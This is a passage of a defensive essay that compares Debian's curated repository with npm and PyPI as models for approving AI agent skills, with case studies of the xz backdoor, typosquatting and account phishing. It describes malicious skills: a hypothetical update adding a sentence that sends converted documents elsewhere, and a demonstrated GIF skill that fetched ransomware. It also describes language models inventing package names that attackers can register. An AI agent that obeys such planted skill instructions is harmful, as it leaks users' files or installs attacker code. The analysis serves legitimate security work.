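# Curated distribution repositories and open package registries as models for approving agent skills

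## Packages, skills and points of approval

People obtain software written by others mainly through curated repositories and open registries. In a curated repository, such as the one run by the Linux distribution Debian, someone other than the author decides what enters. In an open registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, anyone with an account can publish, and whoever installs the software decides whom to trust. Since late 2025 people have also been distributing agent skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to perform a task. A bad skill can steal passwords or destroy files just as a bad program can. The people who run skill collections, and the companies whose staff use them, therefore need to decide who should approve a skill before it runs. Software distributors have worked on the same question for decades.

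### Packages and their authors

A package is a named, versioned bundle of software that a tool called a package manager can install. When a user types a command with the package's name, the package manager finds the package in a repository or registry, downloads it, puts the files in place and records the version so that it can fetch updates later.

The upstream author is the person or project that writes the software. On npm and PyPI, the upstream author normally uploads the package too. A Linux distribution instead trusts a separate person, the distribution maintainer, to package the software and upload it.

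Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, in order to work. A program that converts PDF files may need one package to read fonts, and the font package may need another to decompress data. The package manager installs the whole chain, so a user who picks one package ends up running code by authors they have never heard of. Most package managers for programming languages also run code from a package during installation, with the user's permissions, before the user has had a chance to read it.

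### What an agent skill contains

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools to read files, run commands and call web services. The AI company Anthropic released agent skills on October 16, 2025, at first for its own Claude software, and many other agents now support them (Cano Gabarda, *Agent Skills*, 2026). Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025.

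Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a short block of labelled fields, two of which are compulsory. The name has at most 64 characters and must match the folder's name. The description has at most 1,024 characters and should explain what the skill does and when an agent should use it. Optional fields cover the licence, technical requirements and anything else the author wants to record. The skill's author can also use an experimental field to list tools that the agent may use without asking. The instructions follow the fields and are written in lightly formatted prose, with no restrictions on content. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

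An agent loads a skill's contents in stages to save space in the model's context, the text the model can consider at one time. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates this with a PDF skill. When a session starts, the agent adds the name and description of every installed skill to the model's standing instructions, which takes about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a user asks for something involving a PDF, the model matches the request to the skill's description and reads all of SKILL.md. That file refers to a second file, forms.md, which contains instructions for filling in forms. The model opens forms.md only if the task involves a form. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. The agent can run the script without the model reading it, because only the script's output enters the context.

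According to the Agent Skills developer guide, most implementations let the model decide when to load a skill. The guide also advises developers to let the model read files in skill folders without asking the user each time, because constant permission dialogs would interrupt the user's work. A script can therefore run on a user's machine without the user or the model having looked at its code.

A skill differs from a package mainly in its contents. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, describes an installed skill as part of the agent's effective program and notes that most of that program is natural language. The danger often lies in what the text tells a capable agent to do, with no malicious code in the folder. Reviewers therefore have to read a skill's prose as carefully as a programmer reads code.

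### One difference between two models

A collection of packages is a curated repository if someone other than the author must accept a package before users can get it. It is an open registry if anyone with an account can publish under an unclaimed name without a person reviewing the package first. Size, ownership, technology and automated checks do not affect this classification. For example, ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the agent OpenClaw, is an open registry even though it scans each skill before listing it.

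A single setting can determine whether the same skill library works like a curated repository or an open registry. A company that uses Claude can keep an internal library of skills, and Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes two settings for employee submissions. Under "Requires review", an owner (an administrator of the company's account) must approve each submission. Under "Open", a submission goes to the whole company without review, although on some plans it must first pass an automatic scan.

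Some open registries do without a reviewer because they exist to let anyone publish new work quickly. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, takes this constraint as given in its advice to registry operators, *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023).

### Five approval points

An approval point is a step between author and user at which a party can refuse a package or skill. There are five, and how much the party deciding can see differs a good deal from one to another.

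The first point of approval is publication, when the author decides whether to release and can see all the source files, their history and the reasons for each change. But whoever controls the author's account or release system can make this decision, and the registry's software cannot distinguish a thief with valid credentials from the author.

The next point of approval is admission, the decision to let a new package or skill into a collection. A reviewer makes this decision in a curated repository, while an open registry relies only on software, which checks that the name is free and perhaps scans the files. A reviewer can see the files but has to infer the author's intentions. In Claude's company library, for example, the reviewer sees who submitted the skill, every file in it, the scan result and up to three possible duplicates. The reviewer also judges a fixed version, so the author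 cannot swap the contents while the request is pending.

Accepting each update is a separate decision, which is easy to neglect because the package already has a good reputation. In an open registry, the author alone makes this decision. In a curated repository, a reviewer or distribution maintainer can compare the new version with the old one and read only the changes. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends the same full security review for every update as for a new skill. It also warns developers who use skills through Anthropic's API that a request without a version number fetches the latest version, so any colleague who uploads a new one immediately changes what the company's agents run. Pinning prevents unnoticed changes by fixing an installation to exact content, usually with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the files).

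An organisation can then decide which sources its staff may use. Its administrators know less than the author about any one skill, but they know what data their agents handle, which nobody earlier in the chain does. In Claude, they can bar employees from creating or uploading skills, which leaves only those supplied by the organisation or Anthropic. They can also inspect individual skills. Anthropic's checklist includes reading every file, running the scripts in an isolated environment, searching for network addresses, and looking for instructions to hide actions from the user. A skill that both reads files and uses the network deserves particular suspicion because it could send their contents elsewhere. Anthropic also advises that authors should not review their own skills, but its product does not enforce this for owners, whose submissions go into the library without review. People who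 use an agent at home have no administrator to make these checks.

Installation is the last point of approval. The user decides, or the agent does if it has permission to run installation commands. Anthropic tells users to read the whole folder when the source is unknown, but many will see only a name, a description and a button. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the mismatch between what users approve and what a skill does a "consent gap". Its example is a December 2025 demonstration by Cato CTRL, a security research team, which built a skill ostensibly for making animated GIFs. Once the user had approved it, the skill could download and run the MedusaLocker ransomware without a further prompt. Skills can also reach an agent without being installed, inside a project folder that the user has downloaded for other reasons. The Agent Skills developers' guide therefore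 suggests that agents load such skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted.

### A PDF converter on two routes

Suppose a programmer called Ines writes a skill, pdf-converter, consisting of a page of instructions and one script. Version 1.0 works as described. Some months later, version 1.1 appears under her name. It adds one sentence instructing the agent to send a copy of every converted document to an outside address "for quality control".

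| Approval point | Who can refuse in a curated repository | Who can refuse in an open registry |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Ines | Ines |
| Admission of version 1.0 | A reviewer | No person |
| Acceptance of version 1.1 | A reviewer or distribution maintainer | No person |
| Choice of sources | The user's employer, if it has a policy | The user's employer, if it has a policy |
| Installation | The user | The user |

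On the curated route, version 1.1 waits until a reviewer takes it up. The reviewer compares it with version 1.0, finds one added sentence in plain English and, with ordinary care, rejects it. But this protection depends on the attention of one or two people, and a reviewer who has come to trust Ines may skim the update and approve it. It then reaches every user with the repository's approval attached. In a system like Claude's company library, an approved update installs automatically for everyone who has the skill.

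On the open route, version 1.1 is available as soon as Ines uploads it, or after an automatic scan. Users who have pinned version 1.0 keep it. Agents that fetch the latest version begin sending their users' documents away, and the first person to read the new sentence may be a user trying to find out where the files went. An employer that reviews updates itself can still block version 1.1, in effect running a small curated repository on top of the open one.

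### Identity, integrity and harmlessness

Someone who approves a skill may be vouching for any of three things. The first is the publisher's identity, meaning that the skill comes from the person or company named as its publisher. The second is the integrity of the files, meaning that users receive exactly what the publisher released. Provenance, a verifiable record of the source code and build process that produced a release, extends this assurance to how the release was made. The third is harmlessness, meaning that the content will not act against the user. A registry can largely automate checks of identity and integrity, but neither implies harmlessness, which requires a judgement about the content.

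Identity checks would not prevent the leak if Ines wrote the sentence in version 1.1 herself. She could be exactly who she claims to be, with a verified account and a real address, and pass every check. SLSA, a framework of graded security levels for building software, lists a producer who deliberately releases a harmful version as a threat, but acknowledges that its controls cannot directly prevent it. Many skills lack even the assurance of identity. *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, from ramimac.me, points out that skill names carry no publisher prefix and that anyone can call a skill "official" unless the marketplace forbids it.

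The example for integrity is an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. The attacker proposed a change from a copy of the project's code, and an automated job ran the attacker's code with the project's permissions. That code planted altered files in a store that the release job also used. When the release job next ran, the planted code took the short-lived token that authorises publication on npm from memory and used it to publish malicious versions. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared within six minutes on May 11, 2026. When installed, they collected cloud credentials and login keys, then tried to spread to other packages that the victim maintained. Outside researchers noticed the attack after about 20 minutes. Yet SLSA (2026) confirmed that every package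 carried valid provenance naming the right repository and release process, so a user who checked for the expected origin would have found it.

One can fairly blame the build system rather than provenance. npm's provenance meets SLSA's second build level, which does not require the platform to isolate builds from one another. The third level does, and would have blocked the poisoned store. But isolation only guarantees that the platform builds the package faithfully from its source, so a package built from malicious source would still be malicious.

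Harmlessness also depends on where a skill runs. Koc and colleagues argue that trust in a skill is a relation between its declared purpose, the authority it requests and the agent's setting. A file converter might send files to an outside service that converts them, and might disclose this in its first line. That is acceptable for a publisher's brochures but may be a serious breach for a hospital's patient records. A reviewer at a public repository can confirm that the skill uploads files, but only the hospital knows which documents its agents will convert.

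## Debian and the xz backdoor

Volunteers have developed Debian since 1993, and Ubuntu, another Linux distribution, takes most of its packages from it. Debian 13, the current stable release, came out in August 2025 and contains nearly 70,000 packages. Debian's maintainers take the upstream source code and add build instructions, a description and a record of licences before they upload it. In 2024 an attacker who had become an upstream author got a backdoor past the maintainers and most of Debian's other checks.

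### Upload rights

Debian's archive accepts an upload only if someone with upload rights has digitally signed it. To obtain full rights, an applicant needs a recommendation from an existing Debian Developer and a cryptographic key that other developers have signed, normally after looking at an identity document. Another developer then questions the applicant about Debian's principles and procedures and assesses some of their technical work. This review often takes months, and Debian's account managers make the final decision. About a thousand people have full rights. Any of them can upload a new version of any package, although by convention they leave a package to its maintainer unless it needs an urgent or long-neglected fix. People with the more limited status of Debian Maintainer can upload only the packages that a developer has entrusted to them.

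Contributors without Debian upload rights need a sponsor, a developer who checks the package and uploads it under their own signature. Hertzog (2011) advised sponsors to open every file in a new package's packaging directory, as well as building and testing the package. The Debian Wiki's *Checklist for Package Sponsors* also includes looking at the upstream code and considering whether the newcomer can maintain the package. Nobody checks afterwards that the sponsor followed this advice.

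A Debian package's signature records who uploaded it. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Kekäläinen verified the signatures on Debian's xz packages and cautioned that a valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed those files.

### Review of new packages

A package new to Debian waits in a queue called NEW until a reviewer accepts it. The archive team reviewed these packages until the end of 2025. Since then, a separate group, the DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team, has reviewed them. DFSG stands for the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which define the licences Debian accepts. In Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue*, the team promises to cite a specific guideline, licence conflict or policy violation for every rejection, and to leave public notes on packages it is still debating.

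Reviewers mostly look at licensing and packaging. In Debian's checklist for the queue, the archive team ranked keeping the archive legal first, keeping package names sane second and reducing bugs third. One of the dozens of questions is whether the package is buggy or a security threat. The reviewers said in Debian's Reject FAQ that they look through packages without testing them. The new team similarly expects the maintainer to have dealt with any bug serious enough to keep the package out of a release, according to the Debian Wiki's *The DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team*. Ubuntu divides the work in much the same way, according to its *NEW review*.

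Some of the reviewers' work improves security even though they do it for other reasons. Because a person looks at every new name, an attacker cannot simply register a misspelling of a popular package and wait for users to type it by mistake. Reviewers also reject compiled or compressed files that arrive without their original source. This rule exists so that users are free to read and modify everything, but it also removes some obvious places to hide code.

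Debian's NEW queue moves faster than its reputation suggests. In *Processing times for the NEW queue*, Röhling (2025) analysed Debian's logs and found a median wait of under 48 hours. Within a few weeks, 90% of packages were through, while 2% were stuck for several months or longer. About 400 packages passed in a typical month. On a given day, people see mainly the difficult cases in the queue because the easy ones have already left. In *every day, 10 packages make it through NEW*, Levsen (2025) counted 2,913 packages through review that year by mid-November.

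However, that speed depended on very few people. In *Package Acceptance in Debian*, Tille (2025), then Debian's project leader, reported that mostly one person handled the queue and that reviewers looked at every file by hand. *Re: every day, 10 packages make it through NEW* (2025) quotes Sebastiaan Couwenberg as attributing almost all of the year's 2,913 reviews to one person. In January 2026, with the reorganisation under way, a contributor wrote in *Re: NEW queue processing causes relaxed treatment of security issues* (2026) that the queue was about 50% longer than its previous peak, with no meaningful processing visible since November. In *Bits from the DPL*, Tille (2026) acknowledged that the new team had not received access to the queue in time to start at full capacity. LWN's *Debian DFSG Team announces new dashboard and queue processes* (2026) reported that the team's first announced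 goal was to shorten the queue.

The archive team also kept poor records of the packages it rejected. *NEW review & revision process (or lack thereof)* (2025) explains that when a package was rejected, the software discarded its files and the reviewers' notes, partly because Debian might have no legal right to keep the files. A reviewer who received the package again had no systematic way to find the earlier objections. An applicant acting in bad faith could have resubmitted a rejected package and hoped for a less careful reviewer.

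### Updates

Most updates never enter this queue. Debian's *Processing Times for the NEW Queue* explains that an existing package returns for review only if it builds additional binary packages (the compiled files that users install). A contributor to *Re: NEW queue backing up again* (2006) found it odd that splitting already-reviewed source code into one more package requires a review, while importing entirely new upstream code does not.

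An ordinary update therefore needs only the distribution maintainer's approval to enter unstable, the branch that receives new versions first. The maintainer decides how closely to read the upstream changes. Other developers can check them later, but not always easily. Kekäläinen found that 93% of Debian's source packages have a history in git, the standard system for recording changes, on Debian's own server. The exceptions include Bash and Coreutils, which almost every Debian system uses. Debian also doesn't require the git history to match what the maintainer uploaded, so Kekäläinen recommends comparing full versions from the archive.

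A version moves from unstable to the testing branch after a waiting period of a few days if it has no serious new bug reports and passes automated tests. Debian's migration software makes this decision, and nobody reads the code again. Debian's *News for package xz-utils* shows that ten versions of xz made the move between June 2024 and April 2026, each within three to eight days.

Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that since May 9, 2026, Debian's migration software has blocked new packages that cannot be built reproducibly and existing packages that lose this property. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source under the same conditions gets a file that is identical bit for bit. Gevers later added that maintainers can request exceptions. Borisov reported in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* that over 98% of builds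 were successfully reproduced on each type of processor, with 23,728 good packages. Debian also lets only binaries from its own build machines into testing. If an intruder tampered with one of those machines, an independent rebuild would produce a different file and expose the change. Like the isolated builds that SLSA's third level requires, this check does not protect against a backdoor in the source.

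About every two years, the release team freezes testing, accepts only fixes for some months and publishes the result as the new stable release. Stable then keeps its old upstream versions, and maintainers add individual corrections to them. In April 2025, for example, Debian fixed a memory flaw in xz by importing the new version 5.8.1 into unstable, while stable received a patched 5.4.1. Debian's security team publishes urgent fixes. Less urgent ones wait in a public queue until the release team accepts them. Debian's *Queue Overview for "proposed-updates"* showed 55 uploads awaiting a decision in 2026, with the differences from the previous version attached. Updates to stable are therefore read by a second person, which is feasible because the changes are small.

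### Abandoned packages

A Debian maintainer can give up a package by formally orphaning it, and anyone may then announce that they intend to adopt it. An adopter without upload rights needs a sponsor. If a maintainer has neglected a package without resigning, a volunteer can announce that they intend to "salvage" it and take over if nobody objects within three weeks. Reviewers refuse attempts to take a package from an active maintainer. The new maintainer either already has Debian's trust or works through someone who does. On the AUR, Arch Linux's open collection of build recipes, an attacker has been able to adopt an orphaned package with only an ordinary account.

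Debian has more trouble with people who stop working without saying so. Tille warned in February 2026 that volunteers seldom announce that they have stepped back, which leaves "security-relevant accounts" without active oversight. Debian's team for missing maintainers has proposed writing to inactive people monthly after six months of silence, then trying once in person, and orphaning their packages if that fails. The process would take at least 13 months, and Tille could not establish how much of the plan anyone had carried out.

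### How Jia Tan became the maintainer of xz

XZ Utils (xz) is a set of file compression tools. Its library, liblzma, is part of almost every Linux system. Lasse Collin, who designed the file format with others, had maintained xz for many years as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Russ Cox, 2024) uses mailing lists and code records to reconstruct the attack that followed.

Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and then sent useful ones. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that Collin was slow to accept them, and in May a "Dennis Ens" joined in. Collin answered in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. The complaints continued, and one of the two urged him to hand over the project. Cox thinks the attacker probably invented these people, since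 many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release on March 18, 2023.

Debian vets its developers carefully, but that vetting never applied to Jia Tan, who didn't need upload rights. Debian's own developers imported each new release of xz and signed the upload themselves. Collin had to decide alone whether to trust Jia Tan, and more than a year of competent work was a good reason to do so by any ordinary standard.

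### The backdoor in Debian

On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added two files containing hidden program code to xz's test data. They looked like the damaged or unusual compressed files that a compression tool needs for its tests. A note in the folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that many test files had no source because their authors had made them by hand. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. The release archive, or tarball, that distributions download contained an altered build script that was not in the project's git repository. During a build, the script unpacked the hidden code and inserted it into liblzma.

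The attacker's target was SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote machines. SSH does not use liblzma itself, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it to report its status to systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems. The systemd library they used for this loaded liblzma. Once loaded into the SSH server, the backdoor replaced a function that checks login keys. An attacker with the right key could then run any command on the machine without logging in. The script checked that it was running on a common type of processor and as part of a Debian or Red Hat-style package build. Freund (2024) suspected in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that these checks made the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

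Debian imported 5.6.0 into unstable two days after its release, and the migration software moved it to testing on March 5.

| Debian branch | Backdoored xz arrived | Clean version replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | February 26, 2024 | March 28, 2024 |
| Testing | March 5, 2024 | March 29, 2024 |
| Stable | Never | Not needed |

*xz-utils security update* (Bonaccorso, 2024) also listed the experimental branch as affected. The advisory's range of suspect versions started with an alpha release that Debian had received on February 1, more than three weeks before the known backdoor.

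The early branches also gave the attacker feedback. Some users of 5.6.0 had crashes, and Valgrind, a memory-error checker, reported problems in liblzma. Jia Tan presented these as ordinary bugs, adjusted the hidden code and published 5.6.1 on March 9. On March 25 a "Hans Jansen", who had earlier contributed code that the backdoor relied on, asked Debian to import the new version, and other unknown names supported the request. Sebastian Andrzej Siewior, an established Debian Developer with no part in the attack, uploaded it two days later. According to Debian's changelog for xz, he took over maintenance of the package in the same upload. A trusted person had adopted the package according to the rules, but this did not keep the backdoor out. Jia Tan then asked Ubuntu to copy 5.6.1 from Debian, so Debian's acceptance became a reason for Ubuntu to accept it too. Launchpad's *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1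 (main) from Debian unstable (main)* preserves the request, which described the version as a bugfix-only release.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that SSH logins on his Debian unstable machines used a lot of processor time. He measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He also remembered Valgrind errors in liblzma, and traced both problems to the same place. At first he thought that someone had compromised Debian's package, so he wrote to Debian's security team, and only then found the altered script in the upstream release. Debian reverted xz on March 28, and Freund published his findings the next day. Debian also stopped its build machines to reinstall them, in case the malicious code had escaped the isolated environments where packages are built.

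### The contribution of the staged release

No reviewer, test or migration rule in Debian stopped the backdoor, which sat in unstable for 31 days and in testing for 24. The staged release kept it out of stable, and therefore off most servers that run Debian. It also put the new version on the machines of people like Freund, who run unstable and look into problems that others would ignore. Detection still depended on someone curious enough to investigate a half-second login delay, which a faster backdoor would not have caused.

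Time might still have helped, because Debian 13 came out 17 months after xz 5.6.0 reached testing. The developers of systemd were also trimming its dependencies for unrelated reasons, and on March 5, 2024 they accepted a change that stopped its library from loading liblzma in the usual way. That change would have broken the backdoor's route into SSH, and Cox reports a suspicion that the attacker hurried because of it. Other distributions had less time. Ubuntu was about four weeks from a release that it would support for years, and the Fedora 40 beta had already shipped the bad version. Delaying a release protects users only if someone finds the problem before the delay ends, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take.

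Kekäläinen asks why no packager noticed anything when importing 5.6.0. Open Source Security (2025), a podcast that interviewed him about his audit, called the attack nearly impossible to detect. A maintainer who compared the old and new tarballs would have found the changed script among many generated build files that legitimately exist only in tarballs. The script had plausible comments and resembled the scripts around it.

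*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes a mechanical check in which a distribution builds xz once from the tarball and once from the git repository, then compares the binaries. Comparing the source files directly produces too many harmless differences. Since xz builds reproducibly, a clean tarball should give the same binary as the git repository, but the backdoored tarball would have given a different one. Ordinary reproducibility testing, including Debian's new rule, would have passed the backdoored tarball because it repeats the build from the same tarball.

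The attacker could have evaded Malka's check by putting the script in git as well. Vincent Bernat made this objection on Debian's mailing list days after the discovery, and *Re: Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024) replied that more developers build and test from git, so more people might have seen the script. The evidence somewhat supports Bernat, since the two test files containing the hidden code were in git for nearly five weeks without anyone recognising them. But the script was the part programmers could read, and Jia Tan evidently preferred to keep it out of git, where they would look. Malka's check is worth the second build it requires because it would force such code into the open, even if some attackers would get around it.

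### How distribution maintainers see the risk

Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions after the attack: two each from Debian and Arch, and one each from Alpine, Ubuntu and Wolfi. Four of the seven had worked on their distribution for 20 or more years. The sample is small, and three of the researchers work for Chainguard, the company behind Wolfi, but the maintainers largely agreed with one another. All seven saw the xz attack as a turning point and feared that their communities would find it hard or impossible to stop a patient impostor.

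Before xz, the interviewees' distributions had mainly worked on reproducible builds and package signing. Both protect the route between the source code and the user, which the xz attacker did not need to tamper with. Several interviewees also valued slow, staged releases, which leave time for scrutiny that a fast registry like PyPI does not, and some described this as a passive defence. Others wanted distributions to build only from source code that people can easily read, which would have excluded xz's unexplained test files.

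After the attack, people in these communities discussed identity checks for contributors. The interviewees were all hostile to the idea, which they thought incompatible with their projects' norms and unlikely to work. Debian verifies its own developers' identities, so the first objection seems to concern the much larger number of upstream authors, many of whom use pseudonyms. The doubt about effectiveness is also reasonable, because a well-funded attacker could supply a real person with real documents, and checks would not have solved Collin's problem, which was that he had nobody else to help him.

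Only Wolfi scanned packages for malware. Its tool, Malcontent, compares each update with the previous version. If the update triggers a serious new alert, it is blocked until a person judges the alert harmless. The other maintainers worried about the cost of good scanners and about who would read the alerts. Vu and colleagues then tested this approach on ten programs, inserting malware into one of five successive versions of each. Malcontent flagged four of the ten malicious updates and raised false alarms on eight of the 30 other version changes. Capslock, a tool that lists what a program can do, flagged six malicious updates and raised 12 false alarms. With these error rates, a scanner can help a reviewer decide where to look, but a clean result is weak evidence that an update is safe.

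### The OpenSSL flaw of 2008

An independent maintainer can also introduce a fault that the upstream software never had. In 2006 Debian's maintainer of OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption, was trying to stop Valgrind warnings about uninitialised memory. He asked about the lines responsible on an OpenSSL mailing list, where nobody objected, and removed two of them from Debian's version. One had fed random data into the generator that OpenSSL uses to make secret keys. Without it, the only input that varied between runs was the number the operating system assigns to each running program, which had at most 32,768 possible values.

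An attacker could therefore compute every key of a given type and size that an affected machine might produce, and try them all. The faulty version entered Debian in September 2006, reached the stable release in April 2007 and spread to Ubuntu. Luciano Bello, a Debian Developer, discovered the flaw, and Debian announced it on May 13, 2008. Administrators had to install the corrected package and also find and replace every weak key, including those that users had copied to machines running other systems. The flaw did not affect copies of OpenSSL installed directly from the OpenSSL project.

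The maintainer meant no harm, and his 2006 change passed through the same stages as xz 5.6.0 did 18 years later. The delay before packages reach stable did not keep the flaw out, because the weak keys worked normally and slowed nothing down, so users of unstable had nothing to notice. Debian's change to SSH played a lesser part in the xz attack, by giving liblzma a way into a program that does not use it upstream. Someone who understands the upstream code needs to review each change a distribution makes, and in 2006 even asking the upstream developers did not lead to such a review.

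### DeVault's case for copying distributions

In *When will we learn?* (2022), written before the xz attack, programmer and free-software advocate Drew DeVault argued that language registries should work more like Debian. He listed 22 incidents between July 2016 and May 2022, most of them on npm and PyPI. His second list, for similar incidents in official Linux distribution repositories, was empty. He attributed the difference to packagers who are independent of the software's authors, and asked registries to appoint such packagers and review updates.

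The empty list was good evidence of protection against the common attacks of the time. Typosquatting depends on anyone being able to register a package name, and a thief who steals an upstream author's registry account cannot use it to upload to Debian. The list was weaker evidence of protection against a patient attacker. When DeVault published his post on May 12, 2022, Jia Tan had been sending patches to xz for six months, and the first email pressing Collin had been sent three weeks earlier. DeVault's second recommendation is also stricter than Debian's own practice, which does not require a second person to review updates to unstable.

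Critics of the distribution model object first to delay. Röhling's figures show that part of this concern is unwarranted. Before the reorganisation, most new packages waited less than two days, and ordinary updates do not wait for a reviewer. Users of stable wait up to two years for new features, but they get security fixes in the meantime, and several of the maintainers Vu and colleagues interviewed consider the wait an advantage. A registry can also impose a delay without reviewers by using a cooldown. The delay most seriously affects authors whose packages are among the 2% that wait for months, and they cannot predict this beforehand.

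Relying on volunteers is a harder problem. The attack on xz began with an exhausted volunteer, and Debian came to depend on one person to admit new packages. Debian's new team hopes eventually to let all Debian Developers help with reviews, which would spread the load. Someone would still have to train them, and each would need enough time to review properly. A company could pay its reviewers, but DeVault does not say who would pay reviewers for a public registry.

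The third objection is that review covers too few packages. In *"Critical" projects and volunteer maintainers*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, atnot (2022) pointed out that distributions can review only a limited number of packages and usually want them to be established first. Libraries become established because people can easily install them from open registries. Distributions can also package so many libraries partly because registries present them in a standard format that tools can convert. If every registry required review before publication, new work would have no way to become established. Debian's pace of 400 packages a month would also be too slow, since npm has often received more new packages than that in a day.

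One reply is to curate only what many people already use and keep the open registry beneath it, which is roughly how Debian and PyPI coexist now. This answers the objection about new work but leaves early users unprotected. The work that remains for reviewers depends heavily on how much there is to read. The change in version 1.1 of Ines's converter was one sentence, while a new release of a compression library can change thousands of lines, many of them generated by tools, and a maintainer with a full-time job elsewhere will not study them all.

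## npm and PyPI: typosquatting and account takeover

Most of the incidents on DeVault's list happened on the open registries npm and PyPI. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs npm, and the non-profit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI. GitHub says people publish over 30,000 packages on npm each day, presumably including new versions of existing ones. PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

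### Publishing and installing

To publish on npm, an author lists the package's name, version and dependencies in a file called package.json and runs one command while logged in. A Python author builds the package into archive files and uploads them to PyPI. Many authors have a build service publish automatically when they mark a new version in their code repository. Users can install the new version almost immediately.

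On npm and PyPI, the first person to upload a package under an unclaimed name gets the name. Both registries refuse some names that nearly match an existing one, such as those that differ only in punctuation, but they accept most misspellings. Unlike PyPI, npm also offers scoped names like @duckdb/node-api, which only the owner of the @duckdb scope can publish.

Developers usually list each dependency with a range of acceptable versions. In npm's notation, ^4.4.0 means version 4.4.0 or any later version whose number starts with 4, and npm writes this kind of range by default when a developer adds a dependency. Python projects often give only a minimum version. Unless something fixes the exact versions, the package manager picks the newest one in each range, and does the same for the dependencies of dependencies. Developers get bug fixes automatically this way, but they can also get a malicious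 version that an attacker published from the package author's account a minute earlier.

A lock file prevents this by pinning every package in the chain. PyPI's engineers warn that pip freeze does not produce a lock file, since it lists versions without hashes. According to blog.stephane-robert.info, PyPI also stops accepting new files for a release after 14 days, which limits how long an attacker has to add a bad file to a version that people have pinned by number alone.

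An npm package may contain scripts that run before, during or after installation, which some packages need to compile code for the user's machine. Until July 2026, npm ran these scripts automatically for every package in the dependency chain. Python's ready-built format, the wheel, only needs unpacking, but a package in source form has to be built on the user's machine, which can run any code the author included.

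### Typosquatting

A typosquatter registers a name close to a popular one and waits for people to mistype. Sophos' *Poison packages* lists examples that appeared on PyPI within a week, including beauitfulsoup4, with two letters swapped, and wwebsite, with the first letter doubled. Sophos knew of no outright malware in that batch, but the uploads showed how easily one person can claim such names in bulk.

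In his 2016 bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher measured how often people make these mistakes. He uploaded more than 200 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Some had misspelled names, and others had names that a programmer might reasonably guess, such as that of a module that already comes with Python. When someone installed a package, it sent a short notice to a university server and then warned the user about the probable mistake. Over several months, without attacking any account or exploiting any software flaw, Tschacher got his code to run more than 45,000 times on about 17,000 computers. It had administrator rights on at least four in ten of them.

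Most malware on PyPI still arrives in new packages. PyPI's engineers wrote in 2026 that the attackers who publish these packages either typosquat or plan to send people the package and hope they install it. On npm, GitHub finds malicious code of all kinds in hundreds of newly published packages every day. Each of these packages depends on a victim making a mistake or trusting a stranger, so most probably reach few people. Users can protect themselves by copying the package name from the project's own documentation, and a company can protect its employees with a list of approved names.

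### Package names that language models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist when writing code. If an attacker registers one of those names, the next person or agent to follow the recommendation installs the attacker's code. Unlike ordinary typosquatting, this attack doesn't depend on the user mistyping a name.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and found that 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. Commercial models invented about 5% of their packages, and open models about 22%. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. An attacker can therefore find promising names to register by asking a model the questions that programmers ask.

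The models in that study are now old, so its rates are weak evidence about current models. Today's agents can also look up a name before installing it, but this helps only until an attacker registers the name, after which the lookup will find the attacker's package.

Agent skills can spread package names that language models invent. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found that a set of skills written by a language model included instructions for agents to run an npm package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. People had already copied the instructions into more than 200 code repositories. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. The command looked ordinary, so a reviewer would have had to look up the package to find the fault.

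### The phishing of an npm maintainer

Josh Junon, known online as Qix, maintained some of npm's most widely used packages. In September 2025 he received an email that appeared to come from npm. fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* (2025) reproduces the email, which claimed that he had not updated his two-factor login for over 12 months and that npm would start locking such accounts on September 10. The sender's domain resembled npm's and was three days old. Junon gave the attackers his password and a one-time code. He said afterwards that the email had looked very legitimate and that he had had a stressful week.

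On September 8 the attackers began publishing new versions of 18 packages, including debug, which prints diagnostic messages, and chalk, which colours text in a terminal. *We Got Lucky* (Eriksen, 2025) puts their combined downloads at about 2.6 billion a week. The GitHub Advisory Database's *debug@4.4.2 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025) reports that version 4.4.2 of debug worked the same as the previous version but also contained code to steal cryptocurrency. If a developer built that version into a website, the code ran in each visitor's browser and replaced the recipient's address in cryptocurrency payments with one of the attackers'. It did nothing on a server or a developer's own machine.

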